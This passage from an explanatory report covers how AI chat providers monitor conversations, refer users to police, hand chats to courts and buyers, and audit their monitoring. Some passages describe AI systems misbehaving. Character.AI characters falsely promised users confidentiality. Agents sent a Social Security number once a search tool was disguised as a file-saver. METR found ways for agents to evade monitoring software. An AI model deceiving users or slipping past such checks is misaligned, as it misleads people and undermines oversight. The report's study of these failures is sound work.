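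Paul has rights over his data, but he doesn't know that the chat exists. Even if he asked, a provider might not be able to tell which of thousands of Pauls he was. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators about a similar problem with its training data. If it cannot verify that information belongs to the person asking, it confirms only whether the name appears. The regulators rejected OpenAI's argument that privacy law does not cover ChatGPT's answers when people use them for personal purposes. The exemption for personal use applies to individuals such as Martin, not to a company running a commercial service.

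Paul can do almost nothing to protect himself, so the provider has to protect him. It can delete his details once a review is over and keep them out of training, and it doesn't need to know who he is to do either.

### If people could refuse monitoring

The usual argument against a right to refuse monitoring is that dangerous people would be the most likely to use it. In the earlier example, a classifier caught 90 of 100 real threats and wrongly flagged about 1,000 harmless conversations. If a right to refuse removed 90 per cent of the threats from monitoring but only 10 per cent of the harmless conversations, the classifier would catch 9 threats and still wrongly flag about 900 harmless conversations. That is about 100 false alarms for each threat caught, up from about 11.

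Those refusal rates are invented, and the real effect would depend on the type of harm. A fraud ring would certainly turn monitoring off. Martin, typing in anger, might never think of it, and the surveys suggest that most people don't look at such settings. Monitoring that users can refuse would therefore still catch some impulsive threats, but it would be nearly useless against the organised attackers Anthropic cites to justify storing text.

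Microsoft and Google let certain business customers opt out of human review, so they evidently do not think it must cover everyone. They can vet a hospital or a bank before granting an exemption, but vetting millions of consumers would mean collecting identity documents, which many people would find more intrusive than the monitoring.

Providers could also let consumers refuse human review of their chats but not automated checks. Software could still block instructions for a weapon, so a wrongdoer would gain little by refusing. This would work badly for threats of violence, because nobody could judge whether Martin was serious. And if Ines were banned by mistake, no person could correct the ban unless she let someone read her chapter.

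The argument for compulsory monitoring is strong where the danger is serious and the checks have been shown to detect it. But if monitoring works only because users cannot refuse it, their acceptance of the terms cannot justify it, which is a reason not to describe it as something they consented to.

A provider that relies on legitimate interest makes the first judgment about whether its own needs outweigh its users' privacy, and it has a stake in the answer. Someone independent should therefore be able to check which harms it looks for, how much it reads to find them, and whether it uses the results for anything else. Airport security works on a similar basis. Passengers can decline to fly, but people don't regard a ticket as permission for guards to read their letters. Rules limit what guards may search for, and people outside the security company can inspect its work.

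## When conversations reach the police, courts or buyers

A provider's limits on who may open a conversation apply only inside the company. Once the text reaches the police, the other side in a lawsuit or a new owner, other people decide who reads it.

### Referrals to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it might refer a user to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases at the time, to respect users' privacy. Under this rule, OpenAI might have referred Martin to the police, but not a user who was planning to kill himself that night.

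Treating the two differently makes some sense. Paul can't protect himself from a threat he has never heard of, while a suicidal user has chosen to talk to someone and may stop if talking brings the police. But a better answer from the model won't always be enough to save a life. In September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an exception for teenagers. If a user under 18 was considering suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities.

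### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI made its most criticised decision about a police referral two months before it announced the August rule. In June 2025, its software flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had been writing about gun violence. Reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

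On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and died by suicide, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. OpenAI then told the police about that account.

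O'Leary sent her letter on February 26, two days after Canadian ministers questioned the company. She wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers could now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed a target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

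The letter dates this work to "several months ago", which suggests that the criteria changed before the killings. OpenAI could then have reassessed the accounts it had banned for violence under the new criteria. O'Leary mentions no such review. The review would have required OpenAI to keep the text of those chats, but only for users whom reviewers had already considered reporting, so it would have exposed few innocent people.

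The word "imminent" is also part of the problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, so on timing alone the reviewers were right that the risk wasn't imminent. OpenAI's published rule still requires an imminent and credible risk, and the June account would meet it only if reviewers now read "imminent" more loosely. Users can't tell how loosely reviewers read it, because OpenAI has not published examples of cases that do and don't meet the rule.

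In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at spotting banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds its software uses for violence. It reported 200 or more referrals for the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. People outside the company can't tell whether the looser criteria work without knowing how many of these referrals led the police to a real danger.

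In June 2025, Canadian law let OpenAI decide whether to disclose a user's personal information. The federal privacy law for businesses allowed but did not require a company to disclose such information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life. A company that did so had to promptly notify, in writing, the person whose information it had disclosed.

Families and survivors have since sued OpenAI. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims against the company and Altman. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

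The province itself sued in San Francisco on September 21, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, it alleges that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. O'Leary's letter gives only the company's conclusion and does not describe any disagreement among staff. If the allegation is true, the reviewers recognised the danger, and the leaders who overruled them were responsible for the failure.

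The public has not seen the chats, so outsiders cannot judge how alarming they were. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI would not give them to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province is suing OpenAI, so it may now get them through the court.

The Tumbler Ridge case only partly supports the closer monitoring of users that people have cited it to justify. Software flagged the first account and people read it, so reading more of everyone's chats would not have changed the result. A different decision might have, although nobody can know what a police visit in June would have prevented. The second account is better evidence for more monitoring, but only to detect the return of people already banned for violence. A ban alone does little to protect anyone from such people, because they can open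 a new account or switch to another company's model, and the provider that knew about them loses track of them.

### The Florida arrest

In the Florida case mentioned earlier, a provider apparently did call the police. According to the arrest report, as described by Tech Times UK, a 30-year-old woman told Claude on September 26, 2026, that she intended to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Early the next morning she mentioned a new gun and called the situation a "last chance". Anthropic's software flagged the messages and escalated them to human reviewers, who reported them. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and she faces a charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said the woman had told deputies she used AI like a diary.

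Anthropic has confirmed none of this, only its general policy. That policy allows it to give user information to the authorities without a legal order if it believes that there is an emergency involving imminent death or physical harm and that prompt disclosure may help prevent it.

If the report is accurate, this decision was much easier than the one about Martin. The woman had named a target and a weapon and hinted at the timing, so even the stricter test OpenAI used in June 2025 might have led to a referral.

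The criminal charge is harder to assess. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them, so it would not normally cover someone writing in a paper diary. A prosecutor could argue that a chat is different because the provider's staff may read it. If a court accepted this, safety monitoring would help turn a private outburst into a crime. The defence could reply that she thought she was writing to a machine. A provider can have good reason to alert the police to such a message even if writing it should not be an offence.

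### Missed threats and wrongful reports

A missed threat can lead to deaths, as it may have in Tumbler Ridge. A wrongful report usually does less damage, but the damage can still be serious. In the United States, it may send armed officers to the home of someone who is frightened or mentally ill. The person can also end up with a police record, lose a job or, if they are an immigrant, come to the attention of other authorities. Human review before a referral reduces these mistakes, but reviewers see only what people write, and they seldom know whether someone owns a weapon or has calmed down since.

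The police may know even less than the reviewer. If OpenAI sent them only Ines's question about getting into a workshop at night, they couldn't know that it was for a novel. A provider should send enough of the conversation to show the innocent explanation as well as the threat, although that means handing over more private text.

Therapists have faced a similar choice for decades. In 1976, the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist who finds a patient dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The case concerned Tatiana Tarasoff, whose killer had told a university therapist that he planned to kill her. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff. A referral about Martin could fail in the same way if the police spoke to him, believed him and never contacted Paul.

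Many US states later passed laws on this duty. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states with different laws in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. A possible explanation is that violent patients told their therapists less, or that therapists avoided treating them. This is one estimate, and people may not treat a chatbot as they would a therapist, but it is a reason to take seriously the risk that reporting more people makes others less safe.

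The same could happen with chatbots. If Martin had known that his first angry sentence might reach the police, he might have kept quiet, and the model could not have suggested a lawyer. Someone with thoughts of suicide has even more reason to keep quiet, since the only life at risk may be their own. There is little direct evidence on how many users would stop talking. A provider could measure this by telling some users about referrals more plainly than others and comparing how often each group raises such subjects, though an experiment on people in distress would need care.

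The fear of being reported probably depends less on the number of referrals than on how predictable they are. A user who knew that a provider calls the police about a named victim and a plan, but not about rage or despair, could speak fairly freely. OpenAI's flexible criteria make referrals harder to predict. They may still be right, since people who plan violence don't always spell it out. But a provider with vague criteria should at least have a second person, trained in assessing threats, check each referral that doesn't involve an explicit plan.

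### Demands from governments

In the cases above, the provider decides whether to involve the police, but the police can also approach the provider. OpenAI's policy on government requests depends on which of its companies serves the user (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI Ireland serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and a US company serves most others, including people in Britain.

| What the authorities want | OpenAI's US company | OpenAI Ireland |
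|---|---|---|
| Account information, but no chats | Subpoena, court order or warrant | Order authorised by a judge |
| Chats | Search warrant or equivalent | Order authorised by a judge |
| Data needed in an emergency | OpenAI decides case by case | OpenAI decides case by case |
| A pause in deletion | A valid request, for 90 days and then 90 more | A valid request under Irish and EU law |

The table shows the rules for US authorities dealing with the US company and Irish authorities dealing with the Irish one. Authorities elsewhere often have to go through a treaty or another arrangement between governments.

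The difference between account information and chats matters because US prosecutors can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, whereas a search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for expecting evidence of a crime. The police also don't need a judge's approval to request a pause in deletion. If they sent a request about Martin on Monday and he deleted his chat on Tuesday, OpenAI would keep a copy while the police applied for a warrant.

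OpenAI says it tells users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as danger to someone. It notifies them when a secrecy order expires. The promise covers demands that OpenAI receives and does not mention referrals that it makes itself. OpenAI could therefore notify Martin of a subpoena for his email address but not of a referral containing his whole conversation.

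Governments made few requests in the early years. *Forbes* reported in October 2025 that they had asked OpenAI for user information 71 times in the second half of 2024, and that the company had handed over information from 132 accounts. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users by then. But the figures are now two years old, and police have since learned how much people tell chatbots.

*Forbes* also described an unusual federal warrant from Maine, in which Homeland Security agents asked OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. The agents were investigating a site for child abuse material, and its suspected administrator had told an undercover agent about some harmless things he had asked ChatGPT. Those prompts were distinctive enough that probably only one person had written them.

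The same technique would be much more intrusive with a common prompt. If Paul's workshop burned down, the police might want the names of everyone who had asked about getting into workshops at night, and Ines would be among them. OpenAI's policy requires that a request identify the account "unambiguously", which gives the company grounds to refuse such a search, though a court could overrule the refusal.

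### Chats as evidence

Investigators often don't need the provider's help, because the chats are on the suspect's phone or laptop. Police in Missouri searched the phone of a student suspected of smashing 17 parked cars in 2025 and found that he had discussed the vandalism with ChatGPT. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles cited ChatGPT records against a man they accused of starting a fire that became the Palisades fire. He had asked whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire, and months earlier he had asked for a picture of a burning city.

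The question about cigarettes could have come from a man with a guilty mind, or from a frightened man who really had dropped one. People ask chatbots things they would never say aloud, including questions about fears and fantasies they don't act on. A jury that sees a picture request alongside evidence of a real fire may wrongly infer that the person planned it. If Ines had kept the chat, her lawyer could at least show the jury the rest of her manuscript.

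US courts have begun to decide whether chats are confidential. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York considered reports that Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had prepared with Claude about his own defence. Heppner later gave them to his lawyers and argued that they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps conversations between lawyers and clients out of court. Rakoff disagreed, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collects their chats and may disclose them to others, including the authorities. He also ruled that the reports were not protected as trial preparation, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to make them.

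The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, ruling that a woman representing herself in an employment case did not have to hand over what she had written with ChatGPT. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. A person usually loses attorney-client privilege by sharing the information with any outsider, but loses the protection for trial preparation only if the information goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. The judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person. Warner, unlike Heppner, had no lawyer and was preparing her own case.

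Rakoff treated the terms that let a provider read and report chats as evidence that its customer had no right to think them private, a legal consequence of safety monitoring that users are unlikely to foresee. But in *United States v. Warshak*, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the police needed a warrant for a man's emails, even though his internet company had reserved a right to look at them in some circumstances. Lawyers also send privileged messages through email services that scan for viruses and spam. A court could treat safety scanning the same way but take a different view of a chat that staff had opened.

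Altman has argued since June 2025 that conversations with AI should have something like the protection given to conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. Such a privilege would keep more chats out of court, but it would not stop a provider's own staff from reading them. It could also protect OpenAI, because if it covered the Tumbler Ridge chats, the families suing the company might be unable to use the best evidence of what its reviewers knew. A fair version would belong to the user, and a provider could not invoke it in its own defence.

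### The New York Times case

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's responses to real users to show how often it repeated their work, and they worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence.

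On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output that it would otherwise delete, including temporary chats and chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to people who had nothing to do with the dispute, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26 under an agreement between the two sides that Wang approved. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but kept the data it had set aside under the order.

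For more than four months, deleting a chat in ChatGPT removed it from the user's view but left a copy on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI therefore still had a copy of a 2023 chat that a user deleted in June 2025, though the chat would probably have been erased if the user had deleted it in the autumn of 2024.

The parties also fought over how many chats the publishers could examine. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) accuses the newspaper of first demanding 1.4 billion conversations and then 20 million. The post omits that OpenAI itself had proposed a random sample of 20 million, whereas the publishers had asked for 120 million.

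The chats in the sample date from December 2022 to November 2024 and come only from consumer accounts, so business and API customers were not affected. OpenAI ran the chats through software that removed names, passwords and other identifying details. The company then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that might contain the newspaper's text. The publishers refused and asked for the whole sample.

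OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but a search for passages from articles would miss replies that paraphrased them closely. Chats that never mention the news were also relevant, because OpenAI was claiming fair use, and that defense depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for in general. On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. He held that the law did not require her to choose the least intrusive method. In his view, the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the chats protected users well enough.

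Under those restrictions, the publishers' lawyers and their technical consultants may read the chats but may not publish them. That limit makes OpenAI's word "invasion" seem exaggerated, but a risk remains because the sample is so large. If software left something identifying in one conversation in 1,000, that would be 20,000 conversations. A story can also identify people without naming them, as with Martin and Paul.

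The users whose chats were in the sample were not parties to the case and had no say in it, and most never knew their chats were included. OpenAI argued on their behalf but had its own reasons for wanting the publishers to see less. The judges did weigh users' privacy, but when a case involves conversations from millions of people outside it, a court could also appoint a lawyer to represent only those users.

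Wang had noted that Anthropic agreed to hand over 5 million chats in a separate case brought by music publishers. OpenAI called that agreement irrelevant, but it shows that handing over chats in one case can be used to argue for handing them over in another.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including ones that pose as friends, lovers and therapists. In October 2026, it had about 12 million monthly users, who averaged two hours a day on it. Several families have sued the company over suicides and other harm to young users. On October 12, it filed for bankruptcy and set out to sell nearly everything it owned, including the platform and its users' data.

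Character.AI's characters had told users that their chats were private. One called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without permission (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). When consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

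The company's written policy, however, allowed it to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes this wording from a version dated July 1, 2026. The company was apparently already looking for a buyer when it updated the policy. A model's improvised promise doesn't change a contract, but the company supplied the model, and a user who asked it directly had little reason to look for the policy. Character.AI could have had its characters give a fixed, truthful answer.

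Under the US Bankruptcy Code, a company whose privacy policy forbids it to pass personal information to outsiders can't sell that information in breach of the policy unless an ombudsman has studied the sale and the judge has approved it. The ombudsman is an independent adviser who tells the court what customers would lose and what the alternatives are. On October 27, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, argued that the court could not approve a sale of customer data without an ombudsman. The Trustee called Character.AI's policy ambiguous because "disclose" need not mean "sell". Character.AI replied that its policy allowed the sale, so it did not need an ombudsman, though it was willing to accept one in suitable circumstances.

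*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Judge Brendan Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. He later ordered the appointment after pressure from a coalition of states (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). On November 18, the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, who had less than three weeks before the sale hearing.

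Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for some of its legal claims. According to the Trustee, Disney's bid did not appear to include personal data. The chats were part of a separate $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Shannon accepted the bid as the auction's starting point only on condition that the backer be named, and it was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

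Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract signed on November 16, which required a court order letting the chats move without further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for past conversations. Character.AI made some promises about users' consent and the protection of minors, but they expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after that date. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, also reported that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

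Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could resell the data.

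The data for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. A safety team needs these scores to decide whom to check on, but a new owner could use them, without reading any chats, to find people who had talked about self-harm or eating disorders. Providers promise much more in their policies about conversations than about the scores their software assigns, even though a score linked to a name can be as revealing as the text.

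The auction took place on December 1. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million for the platform. That is about $1.50 for each US account, and the price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Character.AI denies it is selling to a data buyer. It says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the buyer is committed to high standards of safety and privacy.

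The announcement also says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This is a large concession, and the attorneys general had pressed for such protection. But it depends on knowing who is under 18, and a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date may count as an adult. The announcement also does not address someone who has just turned 18 and whose account is full of chats from when she was 15.

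Jones points out that Character.AI trained its models on users' conversations, so excluding those accounts does not remove what the models may have learned from them. In a similar case in 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models and algorithms built with data it had improperly collected from children. Requiring the same here could destroy much of what the buyer is paying for, so the creditors would probably object.

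As of December 5, Shannon had not ruled on the sale. A hearing is set for December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to close the deal around the end of the month. Shannon could approve the sale as it stands, or require the buyer to accept the old privacy policy and honour deletion requests. The buyer of the genetic testing company 23andMe accepted similar conditions in 2025, when a bankruptcy court approved the sale of its customers' data.

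Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before a seller passes on their data. An opt-in would fit Character.AI's stated reason for moving the chats. People who want to keep talking to their characters would log in and agree, and the company could delete the chats of those who never replied, since nobody would be waiting to reopen them.

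## How monitoring is tested and audited

Users can't observe how a provider monitors chats, so they depend on tests by the provider or by outsiders. These tests need to check both whether the monitoring catches dangerous conversations and whether the provider keeps its privacy promises, such as deleting chats on time. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, a provider could catch nearly every threat while its staff browsed chats out of curiosity.

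### Hits, misses and false alarms

Recall is the share of real violations that a system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million conversations people have with a chatbot in a month are dangerous. A fast classifier screens every conversation, with 90 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. A slower classifier then rechecks the flagged conversations, with 90 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

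| | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the screen | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| After the recheck | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% | 81% |

The recheck keeps about 99,000 harmless conversations away from human readers, but it also drops 90 real threats. At five minutes per conversation, reviewers would need about 8,400 hours to read everything the screen flagged, and about 150 hours to read what remains after the recheck.

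These figures assume that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. If the screen wrongly flags a burglary scene, the recheck will often make the same mistake, because both respond to the same alarming words. If the recheck wrongly upheld 10 per cent of the screen's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 10,000 harmless conversations would remain, and precision would be about 7 per cent. Recall might be better than the table suggests, because the threats that the screen catches are probably the more obvious ones, and the recheck may catch nearly all of them. A provider should therefore test the whole system instead of multiplying the scores of its parts.

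### Finding what the software missed

A provider can measure precision from reviewers' verdicts on flagged conversations. To measure recall, it also has to know about the threats its software missed, but normally nobody reads unflagged conversations. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on public chats, they checked only flagged replies, so they could not estimate recall or how common the behaviours they were looking for were.

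Sometimes a provider learns that its monitoring missed a threat after someone gets hurt. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account only after her name became public. Such cases deserve close study, but there are too few to estimate how often monitoring misses threats.

Reviewers could read a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the example, the screen misses 100 threats among about 99.9 million unflagged conversations, or about one in a million, so reviewers would have to read about a million private conversations to expect to find one. If they read 3,000 and found no threats, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged conversations is dangerous, which would still allow for almost 100,000 missed threats.

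The provider could instead sample mainly from conversations that scored just below the threshold, and correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the rate. It could also have a stronger model reread a million random conversations and pass the 100 most alarming ones to human reviewers. Either method exposes far fewer users to human readers, but neither is likely to find a threat that looks innocent to every model involved.

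**Planted test cases.** Testers can write dangerous conversations, send them through ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the system catches. If it flags 180 of 200, it probably catches between 85 and 93 per cent of conversations like these. The test can cover every step from the first classifier to the reviewer's decision, without exposing any real user's text. Testers can also plant innocent conversations like Ines's and count how many the reviewers clear.

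Planted cases take up reviewers' time, and the provider has to make sure that none of them reaches the police. Their main weakness is that testers may write blunter threats than real users do. Karne's experiments showed how far recall can fall when the same request is worded more softly. Testers should therefore word each case in several ways, and people who did not build the classifier should write at least some of the cases.

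**Synthetic chats.** An AI model can write thousands of test conversations in a few hours, and the provider can test its classifiers on them without touching the live service. This doesn't affect users' privacy unless the model works from real chats, in which case personal details may end up in the synthetic ones. But the mix of synthetic conversations can be very different from real use. Akpinar and colleagues' two-stage detector sent 27 per cent of its checks to the slower model on their synthetic test set, but only about 3 per cent on real chats. A provider that planned its staffing from the synthetic set would have expected about nine times the actual workload.

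An average score can also hide poor performance on a particular behaviour. That detector averaged 0.79 across eight behaviours on a measure that combines precision and recall, but no detector in the study scored above 0.58 at recognising when a chatbot claims to have emotions. A system that is excellent at detecting requests about nerve agents may be poor at detecting stalkers, so auditors should ask for separate results for each kind of harm.

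All of these methods need someone to decide what counts as dangerous. That is easy when someone requests a nerve agent, but two careful reviewers might disagree about Martin, and no later event may settle who was right. Having two people judge the same conversations separately would show how often they disagree, but if the chats are real, two strangers would read each one.

### Checking the privacy promises

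Companies often answer questions about privacy by citing a security certificate. For ISO 27001 certification, an outside body checks whether a company has a working system for managing information security risks. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accountancy firm tests samples of the company's controls over several months, such as whether employees who leave lose their access. Both are useful checks against carelessness, but the company chooses which products they cover, and the auditors mainly check that its controls work. They do not decide whether the company should be reading or storing the chats. A provider could let 500 contractors read chats and still pass, as long as it managed their access properly.

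OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's general risk principles as "aligned with" ISO 27001. A company can align its rules with a standard without an outside audit, so a customer should ask to see the certificate and the list of products it covers.

The GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. In the assessment, the company has to show why the use is necessary and proportionate, which certificates leave out. It also has to describe what could go wrong and how it will reduce the danger. A good assessment of chat monitoring would include the reasons the software needs the earlier turns and the provider keeps text for 30 days rather than 7. But the company writes the assessment itself and does not have to publish it. It has to consult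 the regulator only if the risk would remain high despite its safeguards.

Regulators are more independent. European data protection authorities can demand documents, enter premises and order a company to stop, but they do this rarely and slowly. The Canadian investigation of OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2026 and produced findings about two old models. OpenAI had refused to let the investigators examine its systems.

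An auditor can test deletion more directly. She could open some accounts, put a unique nonsense phrase in each chat, delete the chats, and search for the phrases after the promised 30 days. The search should cover the live database, the backups, reviewers' case files and any data set aside for training. Some of the chats should set off a classifier, because the provider may keep flagged text for much longer, and the auditor needs to check whether it keeps only what its policy allows. Finding a phrase where it shouldn't be shows that deletion failed, but finding none is weaker evidence that it worked, because she can search only the places she knows about. European users can run a similar test by deleting a chat and later asking the provider for a copy of their data, but they have to rely on the provider to do the search.

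To audit access, she can match each entry in the access log to an approved case. It is harder to find chats that were opened without leaving an entry. She could ask engineers to open a planted chat by every route they know, including backups and debugging tools, and check that each attempt appears in the log. She would also have to read some of the conversations herself to judge whether a reviewer had a good reason to open them. This exposes users' chats to another stranger, so she should use planted chats where she can and keep the sample of real ones small.

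### A tool that checks agents from the user's side

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes software that lets users check some privacy promises themselves. The software runs on the user's computer and monitors what an AI agent sends to its model and to tools such as a search engine.

1. Four AI models read the provider's privacy policy. For each type of data, they note how the company collects it, what it uses it for, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent retains the types of data that at least three of the models list.
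2. While the agent works, a program called Presidio looks for personal details in its traffic, such as names and email addresses.
3. AudAgent compares each use of those details with the policy and with any rules the user has added.
4. It shows the results in a web browser as they come in, and can block a forbidden step.

In one test, a user asked an agent running on Claude to find more contact details for a friend called Bob. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to use Bob's details, but the user had added a rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools. When the agent tried to send Bob's address to a search tool, AudAgent caught it.

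Another test used US Social Security numbers, which thieves can use to impersonate people. None of the four providers' policies had specific protections for them. The researchers asked four agents to search the web for the user's number, and all four refused. They then disguised the search tool as one that saved text to a file. The agents running on Claude and Gemini sent the number without a warning, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the GPT-4o agent still refused. AudAgent blocked the attempts using a built-in rule against sharing these numbers. Newer models may behave differently.

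AudAgent is less reliable at recognising personal details in general. On 100 prompts from one public test set, it had 86 per cent precision and 75 per cent recall. On 100 examples from a harder set, precision fell to 64 per cent and recall to 52 per cent, so AudAgent missed almost half of the personal details.

Reading the policy by majority vote can reduce errors, but it can also throw out a correct reading. If four models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, an item that three of them agreed on would be right about 94 per cent of the time. However, only one of the four models noticed a passage about temporary chats in the retention section of OpenAI's policy. AudAgent would drop the passage under its three-vote rule, although a privacy-conscious user would want to check it.

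For chat monitoring, the bigger problem is that AudAgent has no access to the provider's servers. It estimates how long an agent retains an email address from how long the address keeps appearing in the agent's traffic. If a task takes three seconds, AudAgent records a three-second retention period, even if the provider stores the address for two years. Zheng and colleagues designed the tool to detect agents that pass on data they shouldn't, and it is useful for that. Finding out what a provider stores, or which employees read it, requires an inspection inside the company.

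### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
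| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment; a public report |

Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see unreleased model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

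This is less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

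The assessors can publish their findings, with limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full findings. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

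These assessments do not cover users' privacy. OpenAI says the first ones focus on models during training and internal use, so they also leave out the monitoring of customers' chats. METR has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again, but its earlier test covered software that watches the company's own AI agents. METR reported in October that it had found several ways for an agent to avoid that software, which suggests that an outside test of chat monitoring might also find weaknesses.

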